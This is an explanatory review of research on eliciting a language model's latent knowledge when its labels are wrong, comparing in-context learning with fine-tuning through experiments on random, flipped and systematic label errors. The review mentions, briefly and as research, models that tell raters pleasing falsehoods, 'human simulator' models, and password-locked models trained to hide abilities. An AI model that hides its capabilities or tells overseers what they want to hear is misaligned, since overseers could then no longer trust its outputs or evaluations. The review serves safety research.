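# In-context learning and fine-tuning as ways to elicit a model's knowledge when the supervision is wrong

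## What is being elicited, and how do prompting and fine-tuning do it?

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next word in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining gives the model a great deal of information about the world but does not ensure that it will provide that information when asked. A base model, which has had only pretraining, may respond to a question with the truth, a popular error or another question, since all of these occur in its training text. Elicitation means getting a model to use knowledge it already has, rather than teaching it something new.

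Both methods usually use labelled examples, which are questions with the answers filled in. In-context learning puts the examples in the prompt, before the question to be answered, and leaves the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on the examples. In both cases the answers come from an overseer, which may be a person or, in many experiments, a smaller model, and which may be wrong. How each method then affects the model's better knowledge is an open question.

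Wrong supervision becomes a more pressing problem as models take on work that people cannot check. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of intricate code, which no human reviewer could reliably judge safe or unsafe to run. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) notes that human labels can already lead models to copy people's mistakes, or to write false things that raters like, and warns that this may get worse in harder domains. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates an older description of the problem, which contrasts a "direct translator", a model that reports what it internally represents, with a "human simulator", a model that reports what a person with limited evidence would conclude. Both can fit labels that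 come from people.

### A model that knows more than its overseer

The running example here is judging whether claims are true. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) give a model a question, a proposed answer (for example, that San Francisco and Los Angeles get less rain than Boston) and the words "I think this Claim is", which the model completes with "True" or "False". Suppose an overseer labels 1,000 such claims and gets 700 right, while the same model, after training on correct labels, gets 900 right. The model is then right and the overseer wrong on at least 200 claims. On those claims, the overseer's labels can't teach the model the right answer. At most, they can make clear what kind of judgement the task calls for.

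Wen and colleagues measured a gap of this sort. The task was to pick which of two blog posts was written by a man, when the other was written by a woman. Human annotators were right on 60% of the test pairs. A pretrained model was right on 80%, whether it used correct labels or labels it had generated itself, so the skill cannot have come from the annotators. However, no method can elicit knowledge the model does not have. When the same researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun over poems that do not, the model's own labels were no better than guessing, so an overseer with that preference would have to teach it to the model.

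A model's latent knowledge is whatever prompting, training or reading its internal activity can reveal, whether or not the model produces it by default. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) quantifies part of this idea. For each question, it collects correct answers and plausible wrong ones, scores every answer by some method, and calculates the share of correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. With one correct answer and four wrong ones, a method that scores the correct answer above three of the four gets 0.75. The method may use only the probabilities the model assigns to its output, or it may use the model's activations, which are the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer.

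Across three open models and about 1,700 questions, the inside score was higher than the best outside score by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. On 9% of the questions, the inside score ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The information is therefore in the network. But the inside score came from a small classifier that needed about 2,000 questions with reliable labels, so an overseer without good labels could not have extracted the information this way.

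### What a labelled example does in a prompt

Suppose the prompt holds sixteen claims, each followed by "True" or "False", and then a seventeenth with the verdict missing. The model computes

$$P_\theta(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{16}, y_{16}, x)$$

where the $x_i$ are the labelled claims, the $y_i$ their labels, $x$ the new claim and $\theta$ the weights. The experimenter compares the probability of "True" with that of "False" and takes the larger as the verdict. The labels are part of the text on which the model conditions, just as the wording of the claims is. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, who made the method widely known with GPT-3, defined it by the absence of any weight update. They distinguished zero-shot prompting (an instruction and no examples) from few-shot prompting, for which they typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as GPT-3's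 window of 2,048 tokens would hold. Longer windows have since made room for many-shot prompts, with dozens to hundreds.

Researchers can observe part of how a model gets from the examples in its prompt to an answer. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes the text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every position draw information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step then processes each position separately. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) traced this flow in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two small models by present standards. In the early layers, each label word gathers information from the example before it. In the later layers, the position that will produce the answer draws on those label words. Cutting the label words off from the preceding text in the first five layers changed the models' answers markedly,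 but doing so in the last five layers made almost no difference. If larger models work the same way, the final answer draws directly on the label words, including any that are wrong.

The whole effect ends with the prompt. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, make the comparison with training exact. Let $a$ be the output of the attention step for the new claim without the examples, let $\delta$ be the difference that the examples make to it, and let $W$ be the first weight matrix of the feed-forward step. The network computes $W(a+\delta)$. It would have computed the same thing without the examples if its weights had been $W + \Delta W$, with

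$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2},$$

because $\Delta W\,a = W\delta$. (Real transformers also have connections that skip a step, and these add a second, simpler correction.) A prompt therefore acts like a very small edit of the weights, but one that no machine ever carries out or stores, and that differs for every new claim because it depends on $a$. The identity holds for any prompt and even for an untrained network with random weights, so one cannot infer from it that the implied edit is a sensible one.

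### What a labelled example does in fine-tuning

In fine-tuning the edit is real. The model reads one claim and assigns a probability $p$ to "True". The training program compares this with the label $y$, which is 1 for "True" and 0 for "False", by means of the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right].$$

It then computes how the loss would change with each weight and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

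Suppose a model gives a probability of $p = 0.1$ to the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. If the overseer labels the claim "False" ($y = 0$), the loss is $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.11. If the overseer shares the misconception and labels it "True" ($y = 1$), the loss is $-\log 0.1$, or about 2.30. The gradient of the loss with respect to the raw score from which the network computes $p$ is $p - y$, which has size 0.1 for the correct label and 0.9 for the wrong one. The label that contradicts the model's confident and correct judgment therefore produces a gradient nine times as large as the label that agrees with it.

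Each fine-tuning step changes the model only a little, but training takes many steps. In their experiments on language tasks, Burns and colleagues made two passes through the data, in batches of 32 examples. After training, the examples are no longer needed, because their effect remains in the weights, which the model uses for every later question on any subject.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), introduced in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and trains only an addition to it, so the model computes with $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ is a tall, thin matrix and $A$ a short, wide one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an addition of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model, and subtracting $BA$ afterwards restores the original. A lasting change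 to the weights can therefore be reversed if someone keeps the old weights or the addition.

Researchers are still working out how much LoRA differs from full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded what the added matrices could hold. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure. The latest comparison, *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026), covers six parameter-efficient methods and finds that LoRA most consistently limits forgetting, measured as the loss in predicting encyclopaedia text after training on mathematics or code. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to preserve a model's knowledge,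 but the models were trained on standard datasets, not on an overseer's mistakes.

### Random errors, flipped labels and systematic errors

An overseer who is right on 700 of 1,000 claims can be wrong on the other 300 in very different ways. Much of the disagreement between published results arises because experimenters used different kinds of error.

Random errors do not depend on what a claim is about. For example, an annotator might mean to label the rainfall claim "True" but enter "False" by mistake. Suppose this happens to 30% of claims. Among true claims, 70% are still labelled "True", so the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives "True" a probability of $p = 0.7$. Among false claims, it is lowest at $p = 0.3$. Both values are on the correct side of one half, so a model that fits the labels as well as it can without memorising individual ones still gives the right verdict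 on every claim it understands, though with less confidence.

With flipped labels, the experimenter deliberately marks every true claim "False" and every false claim "True". The labels are 0% accurate, but anyone who notices the reversal can get the same information from them as from correct labels. Experimenters use them mainly to test whether a model follows its examples or its prior understanding of the words.

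Systematic errors follow a pattern that a model could learn. The overseer marks "True" beside every claim that most people believe, including the one about the Great Wall. If all 300 errors are of this kind, the rule "is this what people commonly think?" predicts all 1,000 labels, while the truth predicts only 700. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) give a cleaner example using arithmetic in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. Their false overseer accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it labels 23 + 45 = 78 true and 23 + 45 = 68 false. Both standards reject 23 + 45 = 51, so the false overseer's labels are not simply the correct labels reversed.

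Whether a model settles on the truth or on the overseer's rule depends partly on salience, meaning how readily the model identifies a concept as the one a set of examples is about. Truth is not guaranteed to be the most salient concept, and Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs and political leaning among the features that may be more salient. Errors in supervision are also seldom purely random in practice. Burns and colleagues observe that a weak model's mistakes depend on the example, which makes them much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

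### The performance gap recovered

To compare methods one needs a measure of how much of the model's advantage survives the overseer's labels. Burns and colleagues use three accuracies: that of the overseer, that of the model trained on the overseer's labels (weak labels, when the overseer is the less capable of the two), and that of the same model trained on gold labels, meaning labels taken as correct. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

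$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{accuracy with weak labels} - \text{accuracy of the overseer}}{\text{accuracy with gold labels} - \text{accuracy of the overseer}}.$$

In the running example, the overseer scores 70% and the gold-trained model scores 90%. A model that imitates the overseer perfectly also scores 70%, so its PGR is zero. A model that scores 80% has a PGR of (80 − 70)/(90 − 70) = 50%, one that scores 90% has a PGR of 100%, and one that scores 66% has a PGR of −20%. A model can imitate the overseer perfectly on new claims only if the overseer's errors are systematic, because random errors can't be predicted from the claim.

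A model can have a PGR of zero without imitating its overseer. It could be right on all 300 claims that the overseer got wrong and on only 400 of the other 700. Its accuracy would again be 70%, but it would agree with the overseer only 40% of the time. The gold-trained model is also an imperfect measure of what the model already knew, because training on gold labels may teach it something new. PGR becomes erratic when the gap between floor and ceiling is small. Mallen and colleagues, who use a ranking score instead of accuracy, had one dataset on which floor and ceiling both rounded to 0.64, and one method's PGR there was −23.8, or −2,380%.

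### What it can mean to preserve knowledge

PGR measures performance from a model's outputs. People who ask whether a method preserves latent knowledge are often asking about outputs too. For example, they want to know whether a model still says that the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon after being prompted or fine-tuned with the overseer's labels.

A model may also retain the knowledge internally when its answers are wrong. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". They then fitted a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's activations as input, to recover the correct answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.867 in Alice's contexts and 0.862 in Bob's, so the correct answers were almost as easy to recover when the model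 was trained to give wrong ones. The test was favourable because the same training run included Alice's correct answers, which rewarded the network for keeping track of them. Burns and colleagues instead fine-tuned on weak labels alone. A probe fitted afterwards with gold labels reached 78%, against 72% for a probe on the original base model, so training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to recover. In both experiments, though, fitting the probe required correct labels that a real overseer lacks.

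Finally, knowledge may be recoverable, meaning that a later intervention can bring back the correct behaviour. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the ability without the password. Poor answers after fine-tuning are therefore weak evidence that the training erased any knowledge. In-context learning doesn't change the weights, so although a misleading prompt can spoil the answers, and perhaps the activations, removing it always restores the model's original behaviour.

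## Does in-context learning ignore wrong labels?

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) reported that the models it tested answered almost as well when the examples in the prompt had random labels as when they had correct ones. If that holds generally, in-context learning could bring out a model's knowledge even when the overseer is mistaken, because the model would use the examples only to identify the task. Later work has confirmed part of the finding and contradicted the rest.

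### The random-label experiment

Min and colleagues used six language models, ranging from GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. They ran each model with two methods, making twelve set-ups in total. The direct method compares the probabilities of the possible labels given the text. The channel method computes how probable the text would be after each label and picks the label that makes the text most probable.

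The 26 datasets covered sentiment, paraphrase, logical inference between sentences, hate speech, question answering and sentence completion. Sixteen were classification tasks and ten were multiple choice. Each prompt held 16 examples, and the researchers ran most experiments with five random draws of examples. They tested GPT-3 and the largest of the open models on only six datasets, with three draws.

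The experiment had three conditions: no examples, examples with gold labels, and the same examples with each label picked at random from the possible ones. For example, in a dataset of financial news, a sentence about rising circulation revenue in Finland and Sweden has the gold label "positive", but in the random condition the model might see it labeled "neutral".

Models generally scored clearly higher with gold-labeled examples than with no examples. Replacing the gold labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, depending on the model. The average drop was 1.7 points of accuracy in multiple choice and 2.6 points of F1 in classification. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, averaged here so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

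Random labels are not all wrong, of course. With two possible labels, about half will be right by chance. Min and colleagues therefore also tried prompts in which every label was wrong, using GPT-J (6 billion weights) and MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 with extra training in answering from examples. MetaICL kept 92% of the benefit of examples in classification and 100% in multiple choice, and GPT-J kept 97% in multiple choice. GPT-J's performance in classification dropped by nearly 10%, though it was still better than with no examples. (When a task has only two labels, making every label wrong is the same as flipping them, a test that *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) applies to small models.)

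Using more than eight examples also raised scores only a little, whether the labels were gold or random. In ordinary supervised training, more data usually helps a lot, because the model has to learn which texts go with which labels. The researchers took the early plateau as a sign that the prompt was conveying something simpler than that pairing.

### What the examples contribute

To find out what it was conveying, they changed one feature of the examples at a time.

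They first replaced the texts with sentences from an unrelated news corpus, but still drew the labels at random from the correct set. Scores fell by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups, so it matters that the examples resemble the text the model has to judge. Next they restored the texts and replaced the labels with random English words such as "unanimity" and "wave". Models using the direct method lost 5 to 16 points, but those using the channel method lost at most 2, perhaps because they never have to produce a label. Finally, they listed texts without labels, or labels without texts. These prompts did about as well as no examples, or worse.

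The format of pairing text with a label is therefore important even when the pairs are wrong. In the most extreme case, MetaICL with the direct method kept 95% of the benefit in classification when its examples paired random news sentences with random labels.

Min and colleagues concluded that the models had already learned during pretraining what a positive review is, for example, and that the prompt helped them apply that knowledge. They pointed out that you can get close to normal few-shot performance without any labelled data by pairing unlabelled texts with random labels. This would elicit the model's knowledge without relying on an overseer who could make mistakes. They also concluded that in-context learning may fail on tasks where the model has not already learned how texts relate to labels.

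Two details of their results weaken the case. On the financial news dataset, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points, far more than the average drop. With the direct method, three of the models, including GPT-J, did not do significantly better than chance on many of the classification datasets. Wrong labels can't lower the score of a model that is already at chance, so including it makes the average drop look smaller.

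### When correct labels matter

In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) reran the experiment on 17 classification datasets with GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights). They mainly used the direct method, scored accuracy instead of F1, and examined each dataset separately. They also introduced two measures of how much correct labels matter.

The first is label-correctness sensitivity. The experimenter varies the share $s$ of correct labels in the prompt from 0 to 1, measures the accuracy $y$ each time, and fits a straight line:

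$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s.$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the sensitivity, and it would be 0 if accuracy did not depend on the labels. Across the 17 datasets, the slope was 0.309 for GPT-J and 0.300 for GPT-NeoX. GPT-J's fitted accuracy rises from 29% when every label is wrong to 60% when every label is right. If an overseer made random errors on 30% of the labels, accuracy would fall 9 points from that maximum, to about 51%.

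The other measure, the ground-truth label effect ratio (GLER), asks how much of the benefit of examples depends on their labels being right:

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{y_{\text{gold}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{gold}} - y_{\text{none}}},$$

where the three terms are the accuracies with gold labels, with random labels and with no examples. On film reviews, GPT-NeoX scored 88.3% with gold labels, 84.9% with random ones and 74.5% with no examples. Its ratio is 3.3/13.7, or 0.24, so about three quarters of the benefit survived random labels. GPT-J scored 90.3%, 53.6% and 75.5% on the same dataset. Random labels left it 22 points worse off than no examples at all.

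Yoo and colleagues limit the ratio to between 0 and 1, which can mislead. When GPT-J had to decide whether two news sentences meant the same thing, it scored 68.4% with no examples, 59.7% with gold labels and 43.5% with random ones. Random labels lowered the score by 16 points compared with gold labels. But the ratio's denominator is the gain from correct examples, which is negative here, so the ratio is set to 0, the value meant to show that labels make no difference. The ratio is therefore informative only on tasks where correct examples help.

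### What an average over tasks hides

The full results in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* show how much the tasks differ. These are GPT-J's accuracies, in percent, with 16 examples in the prompt:

| Task | No examples | All labels wrong | Random labels | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 75.5 | 49.4 | 53.6 | 90.3 |
| Sentiment of financial news | 29.6 | 18.3 | 20.2 | 71.0 |
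| Type of question | 21.6 | 17.9 | 28.1 | 49.2 |
| Whether two medical questions match | 49.5 | 44.9 | 50.4 | 50.9 |
| Inference between sentences (WNLI) | 56.3 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| Hate speech in forum posts | 89.5 | 14.0 | 64.0 | 80.5 |

Random labels lowered GPT-J's score by 51 points on financial news and by less than one point on the medical questions. The medical questions have two possible answers, and GPT-J scored about 50% on them whatever the labels, so it had little accuracy to lose. Yoo and colleagues found the same pattern across their datasets, where models with a sensitivity below 0.1 could barely do the task. Including such tasks in an average makes in-context learning look more robust than it is on tasks the model can do.

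The hate speech dataset had the highest sensitivity, 0.815, but this figure also needs caution because most of the posts are harmless. A model that called every post harmless would get the same 89.5% accuracy and F1 score of 47.2 that GPT-J got with no examples. Corrupting the labels in a prompt made up mostly of harmless posts fills it with "hate" labels, and a model may give that answer more often simply because it is common in the prompt. Yoo and colleagues checked this by balancing the labels in the examples for the imbalanced datasets. Sensitivity fell but remained substantial, at 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J.

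Film reviews provide cleaner evidence. Shuffling the correct labels among the 16 reviews kept the label proportions the same but still lowered GPT-J's score by 26 points. With 4 of the 16 labels wrong, GPT-J averaged 75.8%, almost exactly its score with no examples, so the examples no longer helped on average, although results varied widely from one draw to the next.

### Prompt wording and model size

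Part of the disagreement between the two studies comes from how the experimenters wrote their prompts. A minimal prompt gives only a review and its label, while a more verbose one also asks whether the review is positive or negative. Yoo and colleagues found that the more a prompt explained the task, the less the correctness of the labels mattered, and that the explanation didn't reduce accuracy when the labels were correct. This makes sense, because a model given the question doesn't need to infer the task from the labels. An overseer who is unsure of the labels can therefore get some protection by stating the question in full.

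The scoring method has a similar effect. Sensitivity to wrong labels was lower with the channel method, which may explain some of the small losses that Min and colleagues reported. It was also lower after calibration, which corrects a model's tendency to favour certain label words regardless of the text. Adding examples, up to 16, raised accuracy with correct labels but also increased the damage from wrong ones.

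Yoo and colleagues tested whether larger models, which know more to begin with, rely less on the labels. They used six datasets and five models, from GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) to GPT-3. Sensitivity to wrong labels rose with size up to about 6 billion weights and then levelled off, while accuracy with correct labels kept improving. The plateau is uncertain because they ran GPT-3 only once, but the results don't suggest that size alone stopped wrong labels from affecting the models.

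Another experiment shows that models can learn from the pairing of texts with labels, even though Min and colleagues found that this pairing mattered little. Yoo and colleagues replaced label words such as "positive" and "negative" with numbers, letters or random words, using each replacement consistently. A label such as "1" has no connection to sentiment, so a model can learn its meaning only from the texts paired with it. On eight datasets, the models did better with these labels than with real label words assigned at random.

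### Format, label set and discrimination

Examples can raise a model's score without improving its judgement. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the benefit from examples comes from something other than better judgement. It tested four instruction-tuned models (ChatGPT, a later version of GPT-3, Llama 2 and Mistral) on nine classification datasets, with five examples per prompt. The models answered in free text, and a program searched the output for a label.

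Such a program can mark an answer wrong for three reasons. The answer may lie outside the set of possible labels, such as "neutral" when the options are "positive" and "negative". It may have the right meaning in a form that the program doesn't recognise, such as "none-entailment" for "non-entailment". Or it may be a recognisable label that is simply incorrect. Long and colleagues compared each answer with and without examples, and divided the improvement accordingly:

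- The label-set gain is the number of correct answers that the examples brought into the set of possible labels, minus the number of correct answers they pushed out of it, divided by the number of questions.
- The format gain is the same calculation for answers in an unrecognised form.
- The discrimination gain covers questions with a recognisable answer both times. It is the number that went from wrong to right, minus the number that went from right to wrong, again divided by the number of questions.

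Suppose a model judges 1,000 claims without examples, answering "Unclear" to 100 of them and giving an unrecognisable answer to another 50. With examples in the prompt, it always answers "True" or "False" and gets 60 of the 100 and 35 of the 50 right, which adds 6 and 3.5 points to its accuracy. On the other 850 claims, 40 answers go from wrong to right and 35 from right to wrong, a discrimination gain of half a point. Accuracy rises by 10 points in total, but the model is hardly any better at telling true claims from false ones. Even the 6-point gain from the label set overstates what the model knew, since guessing would have got about 50 of those 100 claims right.

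In the experiments, the label-set and format gains were positive for every model and task and made up much of the improvement. The gain from discrimination was the smallest and least stable. On every dataset, at least one model got worse at discriminating, and on hate speech and tasks with many labels, every model did. The examples corrected many wrong answers but made a similar number of right answers wrong.

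Long and colleagues then made every label in the examples wrong. The models kept to the label set and format as well as before, but their discrimination fell sharply. This could explain why Min and colleagues found only small losses in 2022, because wrong labels damage only discrimination, which contributed little of the benefit to begin with. It can't be the whole explanation, because Min and colleagues compared only the probabilities of permitted labels, so their models could not lose accuracy by answering outside the set.

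For three of the four models, written instructions that listed the permitted labels worked about as well as examples, and adding examples to those instructions helped little. An overseer who only wants the model to follow the format and use the permitted labels can therefore give instructions instead of examples whose labels might be wrong.

### Tests on newer models

Experiments from 2026 support the 2022 study's finding about format. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), which uses language models to detect illicit promotion, removed the labels from 32 examples and found that a Mistral model then did worse than with no examples. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), a comparison of five models, also treats examples as templates for the answer instead of training data. It adds that a model that already performs well without examples has little to gain from them, and that they may even distract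 it.

The claim that random labels do little harm has held up less well. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) repeated the random-label condition on recent base models, using a task in which the model reads a description and names one of four animals. Three models scored between 78% and 92% with eight correctly labelled examples, and between 45% and 73% with random labels. The score fell by 5 points for Llama-3.2-1B and by 32 points for Pythia-1B.

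The same experiment separates learning the answer format from choosing the right answer. With no examples, Llama-3.2-1B ranked the right animal first 95% of the time but gave its name a probability of only 0.002, because nothing in the prompt indicated that a bare animal name would come next. Correct examples taught the model the format, raising that probability to 0.563, but lowered its ranking accuracy to 78%.

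Liu also tried prompts in which all eight examples had the same label. If every example said "cat", the models never named the dog correctly. In a two-animal version of the task with nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", the correct word received less than 0.2% of the probability. Liu attributes this to models treating the words in the label position as a complete list of permitted answers, which fits the earlier finding of Wang and colleagues that the final answer draws on the label words. The wrong labels suppressed the knowledge in Llama-3.2-1B without removing it, since a reading of the middle layers still favoured the right animal nearly every time before the later layers overrode it.

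The choice of examples also matters. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models sort political texts into categories, showing them the labelled examples most similar to each new text. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, 20 such examples raised Mistral-7B's F1 score from 0.548 to 0.774. But on the two tasks with large gains, giving each text the most common label among its nearest examples, without using a language model, achieved 74–93% of the improvement. When the researchers changed the labels on the same examples, the models' answers shifted toward the new labels. Written definitions of the categories reduced this effect but didn't remove it. Long and colleagues had earlier found that models followed the labels of similar examples and did worse when those labels were wrong.

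The models in these experiments had at most 70 billion parameters, and in Liu's at most 8 billion, so the largest models of 2026 may behave differently. For smaller models, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that examples help through their format, their label set and the kind of text they contain, even when the labels are wrong. Wrong labels can also do harm, sometimes a lot, depending on the task, the prompt and how similar the examples are to the question.

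### Why ignoring wrong labels is not enough

A model that ignores wrong labels in its prompt may also ignore correct ones. Suppose a model judges claims with 80% accuracy whether it sees no examples, correctly labeled examples or randomly labeled ones. The wrong labels have done no harm, but the examples haven't elicited any knowledge either. If accuracy is 50% in all three cases, the model is guessing, and ignoring the labels is of no use. To show that a prompt elicits knowledge despite wrong labels, one has to establish that the model does better with examples than without them, that it keeps most of this improvement when the labels are wrong, and that the improvement doesn't come only from seeing the format.

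MetaICL, the most robust model in the 2022 experiments, illustrates the trade-off. Random labels lowered its performance by 0.1 to 0.9 points. Min and colleagues attributed this to its extra training, which they thought had encouraged it to rely on the format and ignore which label was paired with which text. If so, correct labels would also have little influence on it.

Ignoring the labels is a problem whenever they carry information the model needs, as with the invented preference for poems about the sun that Wen and colleagues tested. The same problem can arise when a model judges claims. If it assumes the task is about what most people believe, a careful overseer's labels can correct it only if they affect its answers.

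The errors in these experiments were also mostly random. A model that can learn what "1" and "2" stand for from the examples alone may also be able to learn an overseer's consistent misconception.

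## When do wrong labels in a prompt change the answer?

Flipped labels, unlike random ones, give a model a rule to follow. A model that follows that rule will mislabel new texts in a predictable way, so its errors show how far the prompt overrides what it learned in pretraining.

### Flipped labels and model size

Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, ran this experiment on five families of models. GPT-3 ranges from 350 million to 175 billion weights, and Google's PaLM has versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion. Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, or further training on tasks phrased as instructions. The other two families, InstructGPT and Codex, are OpenAI models of unknown size.

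The researchers used six tasks with two labels each, including film reviews, hate speech and duplicate questions. Each prompt held 16 examples per label. They flipped a growing share of these labels, from none to all, but always scored the answers against the correct ones. Once every label is flipped, a model that ignores the flipping still has its original score, while one that follows it perfectly falls as far below 50% as it started above, so 80% becomes 20%.

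The accuracy of the InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped, so it gave the reversed answer to more than three quarters of the questions. PaLM models went as low as 31%. Small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat and often did not drop below 50%. GPT-3 fell to about the level of guessing but no lower, even at 175 billion weights, so flipped labels could disrupt its answers without reversing them.

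Wei and colleagues concluded that models gain the ability to override a label's usual meaning as they get larger. This is a problem for an overseer, because the models with the most knowledge to elicit also followed consistent errors most closely.

However, text-davinci-002 still had to tell good reviews from bad ones to score as low as 22.5%, so it had not lost the knowledge. Swapping its answers back would give 77.5%. When an overseer mislabels only some claims, there is no such simple rule for recovering the correct answers.

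Like Yoo and colleagues, the researchers tried labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" for "negative" and "bar" for "positive". Small models lost a lot of accuracy and large ones very little. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller PaLM models performed at chance level, while the 540-billion-parameter model did well above chance. The largest Codex model could even learn an arbitrary numerical rule, in which a hidden linear formula sorted lists of 16 random integers into two groups. It scored 19 points above chance, compared with at most 9 for the smaller Codex models.

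Instruction tuning made models better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points for the smallest PaLM. But it also made them less likely to go against a label's ordinary meaning. With every label flipped, no Flan-PaLM model did worse than guessing when scored against the correct labels. Instruction tuning doesn't reliably have this second effect, though. The InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 was also trained to follow instructions, and it still followed the flipped labels. Wei and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of tuning in the InstructGPT models because they didn't know which base models OpenAI had started from.

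Why would size matter? Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, looked for an answer in two toy settings simple enough to solve exactly. In one, a single-layer attention network learns to do linear regression from the examples in its prompt. The inputs vary a lot in some directions and little in others, with variances $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \ldots \ge \lambda_d$. The size of the network is the number of directions $r$ that it can use. The best network of size $r$ gives direction $i$ the weight

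$$v_i = \frac{N}{(N+1)\lambda_i + \sum_j \lambda_j} \quad \text{for } i \le r, \qquad v_i = 0 \quad \text{for } i > r,$$

where $N$ is the number of examples in each training prompt. A small network keeps only the directions with the most variance. It throws away the others, along with any noise that wrong labels have added to them. A large network uses every direction and takes in the noise as well. The second toy setting, in which size is the number of attention heads, leads to the same conclusion, and experiments with Llama models on five language tasks agree with it. The theory is about random noise, though, so it explains the flipped-label results only by analogy.

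### How far a prompt can override pretraining

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested whether in-context learning behaves like an ordinary learning algorithm. They found that a model's answers depend on how the prompt pairs texts with labels, but that adding examples does not overcome the preferences a model brings from pretraining. They also found that a model does not give equal weight to everything in the prompt.

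They used Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion weights on nine tasks, and measured performance with every number of examples that fit in the prompt. They also recorded the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, since a model can become much less sure of an answer without changing it. In the test of the first hypothesis, random labels nearly always made the predictions worse wherever the model could do the task at all.

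Two of the researchers also took 109 private messages they had sent each other and asked the models to identify the sender of each. No model could have seen these messages in pretraining, yet all except one small Falcon model did better than guessing. Those that did must have learned the two writing styles from the labelled examples.

To test the second hypothesis, the researchers flipped the labels and counted an answer as right if it matched the flipped label. If a prompt could fully override pretraining, models would do as well on this measure as they do with ordinary labels. Most did worse, and on film reviews the difference was 34 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 63 points for the instruction-tuned Falcon of the same size. Models were also less certain of their predictions with flipped labels, and this gap levelled off before the prompt was full, so more examples would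 probably not have closed it.

Kossen and colleagues concluded from these results that preferences from pretraining have a lasting effect that examples in the prompt can't remove. But an overseer can't rely much on that effect, because on some tasks it barely changed the largest model's answers. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 matched flipped labels only 2 points less often than ordinary ones on film reviews, and equally often on hate speech. On these tasks, pretraining mostly just made the model less certain, which someone who saw only its answers would have missed. When the researchers rotated the labels for four news topics, so that "world" became "sports" and so on, the same model matched the new labels 51 points less often than the ordinary ones.

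Kossen and colleagues also dispute the claim that flipped labels don't change small models' predictions. The disagreement is partly about measurement, because Wei and colleagues reported accuracy, which doesn't change until the probability of the correct label falls below that of the wrong one.

Swapping the labels on the private messages hardly changed how well the models learned them. The models had no prior information about who wrote each message, so neither the original nor the swapped labels contradicted anything they had already learned. If the same holds for judging claims, a model will most readily reproduce an overseer's errors on the claims where it is least confident.

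The researchers tried three ways of telling the models that the labels were reversed, for example by stating that negative means positive and positive means negative. This improved performance on flipped labels when the prompt held few examples. The advantage disappeared with many examples, and the instructions hardly affected the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The researchers didn't test an instruction with the opposite aim, such as telling the model to ignore false examples. But the finding suggests that an instruction at the top of a prompt loses influence as the number of labelled examples grows.

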